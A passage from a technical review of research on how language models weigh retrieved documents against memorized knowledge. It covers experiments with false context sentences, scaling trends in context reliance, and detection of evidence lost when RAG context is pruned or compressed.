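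*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested five newer models on 450 PopQA questions, divided into three equal groups by the subject's monthly page views. The least-viewed subjects had 27 to 373 views, and the most-viewed had 2,893 to 492,490. Each conflict came from one invented sentence, such as one saying that David Nutter directed a film actually directed by Gus Trikonis. The table shows how often each model gave the sentence's answer under three conditions, and the model's closed-book accuracy. The last column comes from a smaller test of 100 questions.

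| Model | Closed-book accuracy | Sentence alone | After giving its own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.0% | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.0% | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.2% | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 39.6% | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.1% | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |

When the sentence was the only context, a subject's fame had little effect on how often most models followed it. Claude followed the sentence for all of the least-viewed subjects and 98.7% of the most-viewed. Llama was the exception, following it for 94.7% of the least-viewed subjects and 72.0% of the most-viewed.

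The models couldn't answer many of these questions from memory, so in some cases they must have followed the false sentence because they had no correct answer to set against it. A variant of the test suggests that this isn't the main explanation for the three models that followed it most often. In this variant, the prompt repeated the model's earlier closed-book answer before giving the false sentence. Even when the earlier answer had been correct, GPT-5.5 switched 98.2% of the time, Gemini 96.2% and Claude 93.2%. Llama switched on 83.0% of the questions it had got wrong but only 56.6% of those it had got right.

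To estimate how firmly a model had learned each fact, Jeripity Venkata used page views and also counted edits to the subject's entry in Wikidata, a public database of facts, on the theory that frequent edits indicate an unstable fact. The number of edits didn't help predict which answers the models would keep when a document contradicted them. Marjanović and colleagues (2024) had found that edit frequency was a better predictor than popularity, but their questions included facts that change over time. The director of an old film doesn't change, so edits to the film's entry are a poor measure of how consistently a model's training text named the director.

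### Giving an answer before seeing the document

In another condition, Jeripity Venkata put the model's closed-book answer into the conversation as its own previous reply and then presented the false sentence. Claude and GPT-5.5 now followed the sentence about 84% to 85% of the time. Both switched less often for more famous subjects, on about 95% of the least-viewed but only 71% to 72% of the most-viewed. Gemini switched almost as often as before. DeepSeek's rate fell to 53.4%, and another 25.5% of its replies matched neither the false sentence nor its earlier answer.

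A reminder in the user's message had much less effect on the commercial models. GPT-5.5 still followed the sentence 98.2% of the time when the user told it what it had said before. Jeripity Venkata concludes that these models treat such a reminder as more context, and treat only an answer in their own earlier turn as a commitment.

The prompts don't fully isolate the effect of commitment, however. In the version with a previous reply, the user began the next message by saying that a new source disagreed, while the version with a reminder had no such warning. That warning could make a model more careful even if it had never given an answer.

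An ordinary pruning test is closer to the condition with the sentence alone, because the generator receives the text before it has answered anything. Commitment to an earlier answer is more relevant to a chatbot that looks up a source after a user questions its answer.

### Asking for the document's answer or the model's own

The instruction had the largest effect. Jeripity Venkata gave five models the same false sentences with two different instructions. When told to use only the document, all five followed it 100% of the time. When told to answer from their own knowledge, Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini followed it only 6% to 12% of the time, while Llama followed it 51% of the time and DeepSeek 71%. Every model was less likely to follow the document when the false sentence was about one of the most famous subjects.

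The second instruction also included a warning that the document might contain errors, and this warning may have caused part of the change. Models also sometimes fail to ignore a document, as Sun and colleagues found with GPT-5.2.

Of the five models, DeepSeek followed the false sentence the least after giving its own answer, but the most when told to use its own knowledge. A single measure of "reliance on context" can therefore be misleading, because a model's rank may depend on the prompt.

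### Do three situations explain the older disagreements?

Jeripity Venkata argues that the older studies seem to disagree because they tested three different situations. If a model sees only a document, the document's quality matters most. If the model has already answered from memory, or another passage supports what it remembers, the main factor is how well it knows the fact. If the prompt specifies which source to use, that instruction determines which one the model follows. The paper applies this framework to four apparent contradictions.

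The framework works best for instructions, since the same models treated the same sentences in opposite ways when the instruction changed. The distinction between a document alone and a document competing with memory also has good support, because Xie and colleagues measured both in the same models and found a large difference. The apparent contradiction was not between different studies, however. Jeripity Venkata attributes one side of it to a paper by Augenstein, but the reference for that paper has the identifier of the study by Xie and colleagues.

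The framework's contrast between stubborn and receptive models relies on a misread figure. It reports that models in the study by Longpre and colleagues kept their remembered answers about 47% of the time. In the table from Chen and colleagues, 47% is the share of *substitute* answers, and only 17% were original answers. The generator followed the altered passage about half as often as the 2023 models followed theirs, but it kept its remembered answers much less often than the framework suggests.

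Coherence probably explains some of the remaining gap, given that Xie and colleagues compared edited and newly written passages directly. But the two studies also used very different models, and one required free-form answers while the other offered three choices. Jeripity Venkata didn't vary coherence. Most of the models in that experiment followed bare sentences about as reliably as ChatGPT had followed the detailed passages, so a current model evidently doesn't need supporting detail to follow a document against its own memory.

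The framework's explanation for the results with many passages, that their number overwhelms the model's memory, fails because the generator trained with 100 passages had an even lower memorization ratio on Natural Questions when it received just one. What the generator learned in training is a better explanation, but the framework's three situations don't include training.

The framework is still a useful reason not to compare numbers from different setups. A model that follows a lone document 98% of the time might follow the same document 84% or 6% of the time in another prompt.

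### Invented conflicts and real documents

Most of these conflicts are artificial, and those in Jeripity Venkata's study are especially simple because they use sentences that directly state an answer to the question, which leaves nothing to interpret. Some of the sentences were also absurd, including one naming an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE as the father of the American senator Rand Paul. The questions are mainly about films, books and music. The automatic scoring could miss short surnames.

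*A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Hagström et al., 2025) tested how well such findings carry over to real text. It collected web pages retrieved to fact-check claims and compared them with two artificial conflict datasets. The artificial texts exaggerated the effect of context, as Augenstein's review also notes. Individual features of the real documents were also much weaker predictors of how much a model used them than in artificial tests. Assertive wording, for instance, had almost no correlation with use.

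Real documents often confirm what a model already remembers. In *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG*, Yeh and Li (2026) retrieved passages for questions from four datasets and sorted the passages by whether they supported the correct answer. When a model could already answer a question, a supporting passage usually increased the probability the model gave to its response.

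Models almost always followed the invented sentences, but a strong generator would probably follow misleading text left by a pruner less often, because that text may only hint at a wrong answer or describe something slightly different from what the question asks about. For example, a generator that interpreted the shepherd's pie question correctly could reject a sentence about pâté chinois even if it hadn't memorized the right answer.

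### Inside the model

Each layer of a standard language model has two main parts. The attention heads move information between positions in the text, and can bring a name from a passage to the place where the model is writing its answer. The feed-forward network processes each position separately and appears to store many of the facts the model has memorized.

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, identified two kinds of attention heads: "context heads", which mainly promote the answer in the text, and "memory heads", which mainly promote the answer from the model's memory. But *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) found that many influential heads contribute to both answers at once. Strengthening or weakening such a head can affect both answers, which makes it hard to control a model by adjusting heads according to their labels.

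Feed-forward networks can also cause a model to answer with a remembered fact despite the context. *ParamMute* (2025) found that some of these networks in the middle and later layers were unusually active when a model gave answers unfaithful to its documents. Suppressing this activity and training the model to favor retrieved text made its answers more faithful.

Yeh and Li compared the internal states of three open models just before the answer, with and without a supporting document. The states differed in the earlier layers but became similar again near the end. Yeh and Li take this as a sign that later layers favor memory, though the evidence is indirect because it comes largely from plots that reduce each state to two dimensions. Supporting documents still clearly had an effect, bringing Gemma3-27B's accuracy to 65.2% on TriviaQA questions it couldn't answer without them.

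Training affects how models weigh documents against their own memory. In *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions in four subjects, including health and law. Each question came with eight documents, and none, four or all of them were from the same subject as the question. Models trained with a larger share of relevant documents did better when the test documents supported the right answer, but worse when the documents supported a wrong answer or when there were no documents.

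Relevant documents also shifted training toward the attention heads. To test whether this shift caused the change in behavior, Uzunoglu and colleagues updated only one part of the model at a time. Models with updated feed-forward networks were more accurate without documents and harder to mislead. Models with updated attention heads made better use of supporting documents but were easier to mislead.

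A short proof shows why a model can afford to memorize less when it has more context. Let *I*ₖ(ρ) be the least information about a task that the model's weights must hold to keep its expected error at or below ρ, given *k* tokens of context. If *m* is larger than *k*, and the longer context includes the shorter one, then

*I*ₘ(ρ) ≤ *I*ₖ(ρ),

because a model with the longer context can always ignore the extra text. The proof shows only that a model could store less, not that training will make it do so. In small artificial tasks, longer contexts made models more dependent on the examples in their prompts for simple operations on bits and strings, but not for modular arithmetic. Two generators of the same size can therefore differ in how much they rely on context simply because of how their developers trained them.

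## Whether weaker models rely more on context

The case for testing a pruner with a weak generator starts from the claim that weaker models depend more on their context. One way to check this is to give models of different sizes a false passage and count how often each still answers from memory. If the claim is right, larger models should do so more often.

Weaker models relied more on context in an early test by Longpre and colleagues. T5 models of four sizes, all trained on Natural Questions, received passages with a swapped name. The memorization ratio rose from under 15% in the smallest model, with 60 million parameters, to at least 50% in the largest, with 11 billion. These figures cover the training questions and new questions whose answers had appeared in training. The ratio was lower for answers that had not appeared in training, but it also rose in the largest models.

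However, all four models had trained on the same questions, and larger models can memorize more of their training answers, so they may simply have had more answers to repeat.

Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested ordinary chat models in *Context-DPO*. They had GPT-4 write descriptions of well-known subjects, then changed one fact in each. Llama-2-7B-chat, which Chirkova and colleagues used as their weaker generator, had the lowest memorization ratio of the eight models, 29.4%. The 13-billion-parameter version had a ratio of 34.4%, and GPT-4o had 82.5%. Size can't explain most of this range, because Mistral-7B (50.8%) and Llama-3-8B (55.3%) had much higher ratios than Llama-2-7B but are about as large.

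The scoring probably exaggerated the differences. A response counted as following the passage only if it didn't also mention the original answer, but any response that mentioned the original answer could count as relying on memory. A model that gave both answers and pointed out the conflict would therefore have appeared to favor its memory over the passage.

### Thirty-one models and one false sentence

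Fouilhé and colleagues compared many more models, repeating and extending a 2023 experiment by Yu, Merullo and Pavlick. Their 31 open models had between 124 million and 32 billion parameters and came from four families: seven Pythia models, four GPT-2, eleven Qwen3 and nine Ministral-3. The Qwen3 and Ministral-3 families included both base models, trained only to predict text, and post-trained versions, trained further to follow instructions or to reason.

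Each prompt began with a false sentence, such as "The capital of Poland is London," followed by "Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:" for the model to complete. Pairing 218 countries with one another's capitals produced 47,299 prompts. Smaller sets covered athletes' sports, book authors, official languages, and companies' founders and headquarters. A completion counted as memorized if it contained the real answer, and as in-context if it contained the false one.

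Across all six sets, the models gave the remembered answer 24% of the time, and larger models gave it more often. The rank correlation between model size and the rate of remembered answers was +0.53, where +1 would mean the rate rose with every increase in size and 0 would mean no trend. The correlation was positive for every type of question, from +0.43 for official languages to +0.81 for book authors and company founders.

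The trend was less regular within families. The Qwen3 base models had an average correlation of +0.85 and the GPT-2 models only +0.20. Larger Pythia models gave *fewer* remembered answers about company headquarters (−0.56). Ministral-3 has only three sizes, too few for its correlations to mean much.

### What the smaller models had never learned

Fouilhé and colleagues also tested recall without a false sentence, by having each model complete a phrase such as "The capital of Poland is". Overall recall in the Pythia family rose from 13% at 160 million parameters to 53% at 12 billion. In the Qwen3 base models it rose from 28% to 64%.

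No GPT-2 model, and no Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters or fewer, could name any book's author. These small models would therefore score zero, and larger ones would score higher, even if all of them weighed context and memory in the same way. The +0.81 correlation for book authors is poor evidence that larger models rely less on the text, although it is good evidence that they have memorized more authors.

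Questions about capitals and official languages allow a fairer comparison, because models with at least 1.4 billion parameters could recall at least 85% of the answers. These two types of question also had the weakest correlations with model size, which fits the idea that part of the overall trend arose because smaller models could recall fewer answers.

The table includes only models large enough to give most capitals correctly from memory. It shows how often each model gave the real capital when the context stated a false one. Each figure is the average of the rates Fouilhé and colleagues report for ten equal groups of countries.

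| Models | Remembered capital given, from smallest to largest model |
|---|---|
| Pythia (1.4, 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion) | 39%, 64%, 34%, 44% |
| Qwen3 base (1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion) | 13%, 21%, 23%, 28% |
| Qwen3 post-trained (1.7, 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion) | 4%, 12%, 29%, 1%, 12% |
| Ministral-3 base (3, 8 and 14 billion) | 30%, 43%, 67% |
| Ministral-3 instruction-trained (3, 8 and 14 billion) | 87%, 88%, 89% |

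The base models of Qwen3 and Ministral-3 kept their remembered answer more often as they grew, even though nearly all of them knew the capitals, so ignorance does not fully explain the difference. Larger models may also have learned the same facts more firmly. Jeripity Venkata found a comparable effect within single models. After a model had given its own answer, each unit increase in the logarithm of a subject's page views lowered the odds that the model would switch to the answer in a false sentence by 31% to 40%.

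The Pythia and post-trained Qwen3 models showed no steady trend. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model almost never gave the real capitals, although it very likely knew them.

### Different prompts, different rankings

Post-training had opposite effects in different model families. It lowered the rate of answers from memory by an average of 12.7 points in Qwen3. In Ministral-3, training to follow instructions raised the rate by 20.9 points, while training to reason lowered it by 5.0. The changes were larger for book authors, where the rate fell by 59.8 points in the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and rose by 61.6 points in the Ministral-3 model of the same size. A strong generator may therefore rely on context more or less than a weak one because of its post-training alone.

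The wording of the question mattered more than any difference in size. After the same false sentence, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model gave the remembered capital 0% of the time in the question-and-answer format and 95% of the time when the prompt continued with "Of course, the capital of Poland is". The paper's abstract gives the largest effect of wording as 80 percentage points, but its results section and appendix give 95. The effect was much smaller in weak models, at 7 to 16 points for GPT-2 and 23 for the smallest Pythia model. The result of comparing a weak model with a strong one can therefore depend on the wording the researcher chose.

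The models received all of these prompts as plain text to continue, without the formatting that chat models normally receive, and could answer in at most ten tokens. This kept the comparison uniform but put the reasoning models at a disadvantage, because they normally write out their reasoning before answering.

A longer false passage removed most of the gap between smaller and larger models. Fouilhé and colleagues replaced the single sentence with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens that elaborated on the false claim, which is closer to what a retriever returns. All 31 models then gave the false answer more often, by a median of 19 points.

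| Model | False answer after one sentence | False answer after a passage |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 base, 0.6 billion | 89% | 95% |
| Qwen3 base, 14 billion | 40% | 96% |
| Pythia, 160 million | 71% | 82% |
| Pythia, 12 billion | 81% | 92% |
| Ministral-3 instruction-trained, 3 billion | 67% | 71% |
| Ministral-3 instruction-trained, 14 billion | 44% | 75% |

The smallest Qwen3 base model followed the text far more often than the largest when given one sentence, but almost equally often when given a passage. When given a passage, the large models resemble the 2026 commercial models that followed even a single false sentence nearly every time.

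When small models seem to follow the text, they may also be doing little more than copying words from it. In one variation, Fouilhé and colleagues changed the sentence to say that the capital of Poland is *not* London, and checked whether the model gave a higher probability to London or Warsaw. Adding "not" made almost no difference to the smallest Pythia model, which favored the city in the prompt 97% of the time, compared with 96% for the original sentence. In the largest Pythia model, the rate fell from 51% to 9%.

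### How memory grows with size

Studies consistently find that larger models recall more from memory, while findings on whether models prefer context over memory are less consistent. In tests by Fouilhé and colleagues, recall rose with parameter count for all six types of question, and a study of scholarly references found a formula for how recall grows with model size.

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models to list ten references on each of 24 topics. Some topics had millions of publications and others fewer than 50. An automated system looked up each reference and scored its title, authors, year and other details. For 16 models with between 1 and 405 billion parameters, the following curve fitted the scores:

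quality = σ(α log₁₀ *P* + β log₁₀ *S* + γ)

Here *P* is the number of parameters, *S* is the number of scholarly works on the topic, α, β and γ are constants fitted to the data, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Model size and the number of works on the topic together explained 60% of the variation in scores, and 74% to 94% within a single model family.

Smith and colleagues motivate the formula by treating recall as picking out a signal from noise. A model stores more facts than it has separate dimensions, so the facts overlap and interfere. Frequent mentions in the training text strengthen a fact's signal, and more parameters reduce the interference. The model recalls a fact when its signal is stronger than the interference. The data fit this account but don't rule out others.

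Near the middle of the formula's curve, ten times as many parameters raised the score by about 0.22 to 0.24 in three of the four families, while ten times as many publications raised it by only about 0.08. By this formula, a model ten times larger could do about as well on a topic with several hundred times fewer publications.

This result suggests that scale helps more than *When Not to Trust Language Models* found, where larger models remembered hardly more about obscure subjects. The flat bottom of the curve may explain some of the disagreement, because even a large increase in size adds little when a subject is so rare that every model is near zero. The models in the 2026 study were also newer and went up to a much larger size. And they could choose which ten references to list, which favors whatever a model remembers best, whereas PopQA asks about a specific fact.

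*When Not to Trust Language Models* also measures how much each model needs retrieved context. Mallen and colleagues built a system that retrieves a passage only for questions about subjects below a certain number of page views, and otherwise lets the model answer from memory. For each model, they chose the cutoff that gave the best accuracy. The smaller models did best with retrieval for nearly every question, while GPT-3 did best with retrieval for only 40% of questions when paired with BM25, a standard keyword search.

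With a single retrieved paragraph per question, a model with 2.7 billion parameters was more accurate than GPT-3 was without retrieval. Retrieval raised GPT-3's accuracy by only 7 points, partly because GPT-3 answered 10% of the questions correctly from memory but wrongly with the paragraph. Only 14% of the paragraphs for those questions contained the answer.

Weaker models therefore need context for more questions than strong models do, at least on familiar subjects. On obscure subjects, a strong model may need it almost as often.

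### When the passage contains the answer

Needing context more doesn't make a model better at using it. Pandey found that models with up to 7 billion parameters failed "85–100% of the time" even when given a passage containing the answer, and that adding context made them miss 42% to 64% of the questions they had answered correctly without it. The two ranges cover different questions, so they can't be combined.

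Pandey first asked each model every question without context. The failure rate of 85% to 100% covers only the questions that the model got wrong at this stage, and the loss of 42% to 64% covers only those it got right. The 42% figure is for passages that contained the answer, and the 64% figure is for an ordinary retriever's passages, which usually didn't.

| Parameters | Known without context | Unknown questions failed, answer in passage | Known answers lost, answer in passage | Known answers lost, ordinary retrieval |
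|---|---|---|---|---|
| 360 million | 1.3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1.5 billion | 9.0% | 90.0% | 57.0% | 64.0% |
| 3 billion | 13.6% | 87.2% | 45.6% | 53.6% |
| 7 billion | 18.5% | 85.4% | 41.6% | 51.2% |

The range of 42% to 64% excludes the smallest model's two 100% losses because they are based on only 11 questions, while the main results cover 756.

Smaller models gained less from the passages and lost more of what they knew. The context affected them more in a loose sense, but they rarely used it to answer correctly. When a passage contained the answer and a model still failed, the most common error was output with no meaningful overlap with the passage. This accounted for 61% of the largest model's failures and all of the smallest model's. One model was asked which country the Jutland Peninsula is in and described the peninsula as a body of water.

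The losses are probably smaller than they look. Because the known questions all started out correct, a change in a model's output could lower the score but never raise it. Exact match also counted a correct answer as wrong if it was written as a full sentence. A model that answered "Canberra" from memory but "The capital of Australia is Canberra" after reading a passage would be scored as losing a known answer. Such cases made up only 7% to 8% of the failures that Pandey classified.

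Low precision doesn't seem to explain why retrieval lowers accuracy. Pandey ran a Llama model with 8 billion parameters at 16-bit precision, and its accuracy still fell from 24.0% without retrieval to between 16.5% and 17.5% with it. But this test used ordinary retrieval from about 2% of Wikipedia, so many of the passages probably wouldn't have helped any model.

A test without conflicts or short answers gave less extreme results. In *When Context Leads but Parametric Memory Follows in Large Language Models*, Tao, Hiatt and colleagues (2024) gave nine models up to 50 true statements about a Wikipedia topic and asked for a description of it. They split each response into single facts and checked which ones followed from the statements. With 50 statements, eight of the nine models took 66% to 72% of their facts from the context, while Phi-3-mini, a small model, took 49%. With only ten statements,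 Phi-3-mini took 24%.

This finding contradicts the premise that weaker models rely more on context, but smaller models don't always rely on it less. Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest of three Claude models, took 69% of its facts from ten provided statements, while Opus, the largest, took 48%. A low share can also mean that a model added more information of its own, not that it left out what it was given.

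### Setting aside what was learned

If larger models know more and also read better, they might be more likely to replace a remembered answer when the text clearly supports a different one. *Prompting GPT-3 To Be Reliable* (2022) tested this on questions that GPT-3 models had already answered correctly without context. The models then received passages with a swapped name, as in the test by Longpre and colleagues.

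| Model | Kept remembered answer | Gave the passage's answer | Gave another answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 14.8% | 40.0% | 45.2% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 7.2% | 57.9% | 34.9% |

The larger model followed the passage more often and kept its remembered answer half as often. Its memorization ratio was about 11%, compared with 27% for the smaller model. Because the questions were limited to known facts, ignorance can't explain the smaller model's remembered answers. The difference is evidence against the premise that weaker models rely more on context.

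However, the prompt probably helped the larger model. It included 16 worked examples in which the correct answer came from the altered passage. The larger model may have been better at picking up this pattern, in which case the result would partly measure how well the models learn from examples. RAG prompts usually have no such examples.

*Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Wei et al., 2023) tested how models learn from examples. The models saw a series of examples with reversed labels, so that positive film reviews, for instance, were labeled "negative". They then had to label a new review. A model that follows the examples will give the wrong label by ordinary standards, so its accuracy should fall below the 50% expected from guessing.

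The accuracy of text-davinci-002, one of the larger OpenAI models of the time, fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with reversed ones when it was given 16 examples for each label. The accuracy of small models changed much less and often stayed above 50%, evidently because they still used the ordinary meanings of the labels. Even the original GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, fell only to the level of guessing. In this test, the weaker models relied more on what they had learned in training.

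Training mattered as well as size. The accuracy of PaLM, a Google model, fell as low as 31% with reversed labels, but no version of it with instruction training went below chance. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) describes a different kind of training that had the opposite effect, in which the labels are arbitrary symbols and the model has to work out their meaning from the examples. At every size tested, models with this training followed reversed labels much better than models with ordinary instruction training.

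Newer small models still have difficulty with reversed labels. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) reports that Llama-3.1-8B gave the reversed label for only about 52% of film reviews after eight examples, roughly the rate expected from guessing. However, the model had fewer examples to learn from than the models tested by Wei and colleagues.

These results concern labels rather than facts, so they can't be applied directly to retrieved passages, but they help explain why small models appeared so receptive to context in the experiments with false capitals. A model can copy "London" from the previous sentence without understanding much of it, whereas following reversed labels requires it to notice a rule across many examples and apply it to a new case. Questions that need several passages fall somewhere in between, since the model must combine facts.

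### Larger compressors and altered facts

Larger models can also be worse at preserving a text. In *When Less is More*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied compressors that turn a passage into a short series of numerical vectors, from which a second model tries to reconstruct the original wording. They trained compressors with 0.6 to 90 billion parameters, gave them passages containing false facts, and tested whether answers to questions about those facts matched the passage or the real world.

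When passages were compressed to one vector for every 16 tokens, answers followed the passage rather than memory 73% of the time with a 3-billion-parameter Llama compressor, but only 55% with a 90-billion-parameter one. In the Qwen3 family, the rate was 71% at 4 billion parameters and 61% at 32 billion. In one example, a "white strawberry" in the source became a red one, and in another, a blue-banded bee became a honey bee. Standard wording-similarity scores stayed about the same or improved, so they would not have revealed the problem.

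Accuracy generally held up or improved in models up to around 3 or 4 billion parameters and fell in the largest ones. Guo and colleagues attribute the decline to richer internal representations, which leave more room for prior knowledge to interfere, and to changes in how uncertain the models are about the next token. The role of uncertainty is unclear, because they attribute the decline to higher uncertainty in the abstract but write in the introduction that larger models have lower uncertainty.

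This result gives some support to the premise that weaker models rely more on context, since the larger models drew on their memory even when their only task was to reproduce the text. But the compressed vectors had already lost information, so the models had to fill the gaps. A generator that reads a full passage has no such gaps. A pruner like Provence also can't introduce a red strawberry, because it only deletes text.

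### Where the premise holds

Weaker models rely more on context in the sense that they need it more. They remember fewer facts, so more of their correct answers have to come from the context. The evidence for this comes from recall tests that involve no conflicting text.

Smaller models were worse at using the context they were given. They were worse at extracting answers in Pandey's tests and worse at learning from reversed labels, and the word "not" had no effect on the smallest Pythia model.

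Whether weaker models more often *follow* the text over their own memory depends on the family, the post-training and the prompt. Among the base models of Qwen3 and Ministral-3, the weaker ones followed the context more often when it was one false sentence. This difference almost disappeared in Qwen3 when the context was a passage. Among the GPT-3 models, the stronger ones followed the context more often. None of these experiments compared model sizes in a way that separates *complying* with an instruction to use only the context from other abilities.

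Chirkova and colleagues could therefore have justified their choice more precisely by saying that a weaker generator can answer less from memory. But a smaller model that remembers less usually also reads less well, which makes it harder to detect when pruning has deleted evidence. How much more a weaker model needs the context also depends on the questions. The difference should be large on Natural Questions, which mostly concern well-known subjects, and small on PopQA questions about the least-known subjects, which even GPT-3 could seldom answer from memory.

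## Whether a model can still answer after its evidence is deleted

The second premise in the case for a weak generator is that a strong one keeps more of its correct answers after a pruner deletes the evidence, because it remembers them. But a generator can also answer correctly because a remaining sentence supports the answer or because it guessed well. And a generator that remembers the answer may still decline to give it.

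### Unchanged answers

*SELD* (Lei and Liu, 2026) studies silent evidence loss, where compression removes evidence but the generator's answer stays the same. In its example, a compressor removes the sentence in a US travel guide that says to drive on the right. One model still answers "the right" by default, so comparing its answers before and after compression doesn't reveal the loss. A second model given the same shortened guide answers "the left" by default.

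Deleting any text can change an answer, so Lei and Liu made two versions of each context, one without a sentence that annotators had marked as evidence and one without another sentence of exactly the same token length from the same paragraph. In their development data, neither deletion changed the answer in 63% to 78% of pairs. Their main test used new questions from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA, a similar dataset, and 66% to 72% of the usable questions had at least one such pair.

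A model can give the same answer after its evidence is deleted and still be wrong. MuSiQue includes alternative contexts labeled as unable to support an answer. When generators had answered a question correctly from the full context, they gave the same correct answer from the unanswerable context 18.3% to 22.4% of the time. Lei and Liu also tried a control context of the same length that kept the key paragraphs. When a generator gave the same answer with all three contexts, that answer was correct only 15% to 29% of the time. Many unchanged answers were therefore already wrong with the full context, so deleting evidence couldn't make them less accurate.

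Deleting evidence can change one model's answer even when it leaves another's unchanged. In 6 of 10 pairings, when the first model's answer stayed the same, deleting the evidence changed the second model's answer more often than the control deletion did. The second model's F1 score clearly fell in only one of the ten pairings.

### Detecting the loss from the other answers

Lei and Liu's detector, also called SELD, compares how a generator ranks all possible answers before and after compression. Just before the generator writes its answer, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. SELD takes the logarithms of these probabilities and subtracts their average, which gives a list **o** for the original context and a list **x** for the shortened one. The score is

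SELD = 1 − (**o** · **x**) / (‖**o**‖ ‖**x**‖)

This is one minus the correlation between the two lists. It is 0 if the generator has merely become more or less confident overall, and it rises when the pattern of preferences changes. Here is an invented example with a vocabulary of four words:

| Context | right | left | middle | Tuesday | SELD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full guide | 6 | 0 | −2 | −4 | |
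| Harmless sentence deleted | 4.5 | 0 | −1.5 | −3 | 0 |
| Evidence deleted | 5 | 3 | −4 | −4 | 0.11 |

The generator answers "right" in all three cases. Without the evidence, however, "left" has become a serious competitor.

Among pairs with unchanged answers, SELD scored the evidence deletion higher than the control deletion 82.7% of the time, where chance would be 50%. Lei and Liu compared this with two baselines they had chosen in advance. Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, scored the evidence deletion higher 70.3% of the time, and the drop in the probability of the original answer did so 53.9% of the time. Both baselines depend mostly on the most likely answers, which barely change in a silent loss. SELD worked just as well after Lei and Liu removed the 1,000 most likely tokens from the calculation.

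A baseline added later, a reranker that scored only how relevant the deleted sentence was to the question, did better than either of these. It reached 75.7% without using the generator, so SELD's advantage over a direct check of the deleted text is about 7 points.

The method also worked when Lei and Liu edited the output of real compressors. In text that LLMLingua2 had cut to half its length, SELD identified the version without evidence 83.2% of the time, compared with 74.4% for Jensen–Shannon divergence. In Provence's output, the figures were 73.3% and 60.7%, but too few answers stayed the same to measure silent loss separately.

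All of these comparisons are between two matched edits of the same context. Lei and Liu also compared LLMLingua2's ordinary outputs across different questions, to see whether a higher score meant that less evidence had survived. On this test, SELD did no better than Jensen–Shannon divergence, and both were close to chance. For finding answers that compression has made wrong, comparing the answers before and after compression is much more reliable than SELD.

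### Small and large generators compared

Lei and Liu's results for individual models allow a comparison of how much evidence loss stronger and weaker generators hide, although the study wasn't designed to test this. The first column below comes from the single-sentence deletions. For the second, they replaced all the evidence words left in LLMLingua2's output with other words from the source, and made a control version by replacing non-evidence words instead. The second column counts the questions where the answer was the same with the full context, the compressed text and both edited versions. The last column shows how much lower F1 was without the evidence words than in the control version.

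| Generator | Unchanged, one sentence deleted | Unchanged, compressed text edited | Correct MuSiQue answers that reappeared | F1 points lost with the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 770 of 1,116 (69.0%) | 250 of 873 (28.6%) | 46 of 252 (18.3%) | 25.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 666 of 985 (67.6%) | 240 of 839 (28.6%) | 58 of 292 (19.9%) | 33.0 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 786 of 1,186 (66.3%) | 288 of 1,117 (25.8%) | 64 of 286 (22.4%) | 32.0 |
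| Qwen2.5-14B | 801 of 1,116 (71.8%) | 326 of 873 (37.3%) | 103 of 460 (22.4%) | 34.0 |

The two Qwen2.5 models are the fairest comparison because they belong to one family and received the same deletions. The larger one kept its answer more often in all three tests, but the difference is clear only for the edited compressed text, where it is nearly 9 points. On MuSiQue, the only test limited to correct answers, the difference is about 4 points, with a rough 95% interval from −2 to +10. The 7-billion-parameter models don't fit a steady trend, and Olmo kept its answer less often than the smallest model in two of the tests.

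This weakly supports the premise, but the larger Qwen model also lost more when the evidence was deleted. Its F1 score fell by 34.0 points, compared with 25.2 for the smaller one. On MuSiQue, it no longer gave 357 of its correct answers, compared with 206. It kept a slightly larger share of its correct answers, but lost more in total because it had started with far more. In these tests, missing evidence was therefore easier to detect with the stronger generator.

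The strongest current models remember far more than any of these four, so they could still answer a much larger share of the questions after the evidence is deleted.

### Reasons an answer survives

Memory explained few of the unchanged answers. Lei and Liu used an automatic check to find deletions that removed the last mention of either the answer or a name needed to connect two facts. Generators kept their answers after 751 of these deletions, but could answer correctly without any context in only 87 of those cases. This probably understates the role of memory somewhat. Some of the 751 answers were wrong to begin with, so a correct answer from memory could not have explained them. The remaining text may also have helped a generator recall something that the question alone did not.

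The remaining text often still contains the deleted information. In 1,301 of the 4,459 pairs, the deletion did not remove the last mention of the answer or of a connecting name. Annotators mark sentences that support an answer, but they may not mark all of them.

A model can also still answer by guessing, especially when there are only two options. One question asks whether Herbert Lang and Jason Goss were born in the same place. Lei and Liu deleted the sentence giving Lang's birthplace in Germany, and Olmo-3-7B still answered "No", which is a good guess for almost any two people. Jensen–Shannon divergence was higher when they deleted a control sentence about an expedition Lang led, while SELD was higher when they deleted the birthplace sentence. They chose this case as an illustration, and SELD failed to rank the evidence deletion higher in about as many pairs.

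Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, found similar explanations in larger models. They call a context sufficient if it contains enough information to support a plausible, definite answer to the question, even if that answer is wrong. They used Gemini 1.5 Pro to label each pair of question and context by this definition, and its labels matched human labels in 93% of 115 test cases.

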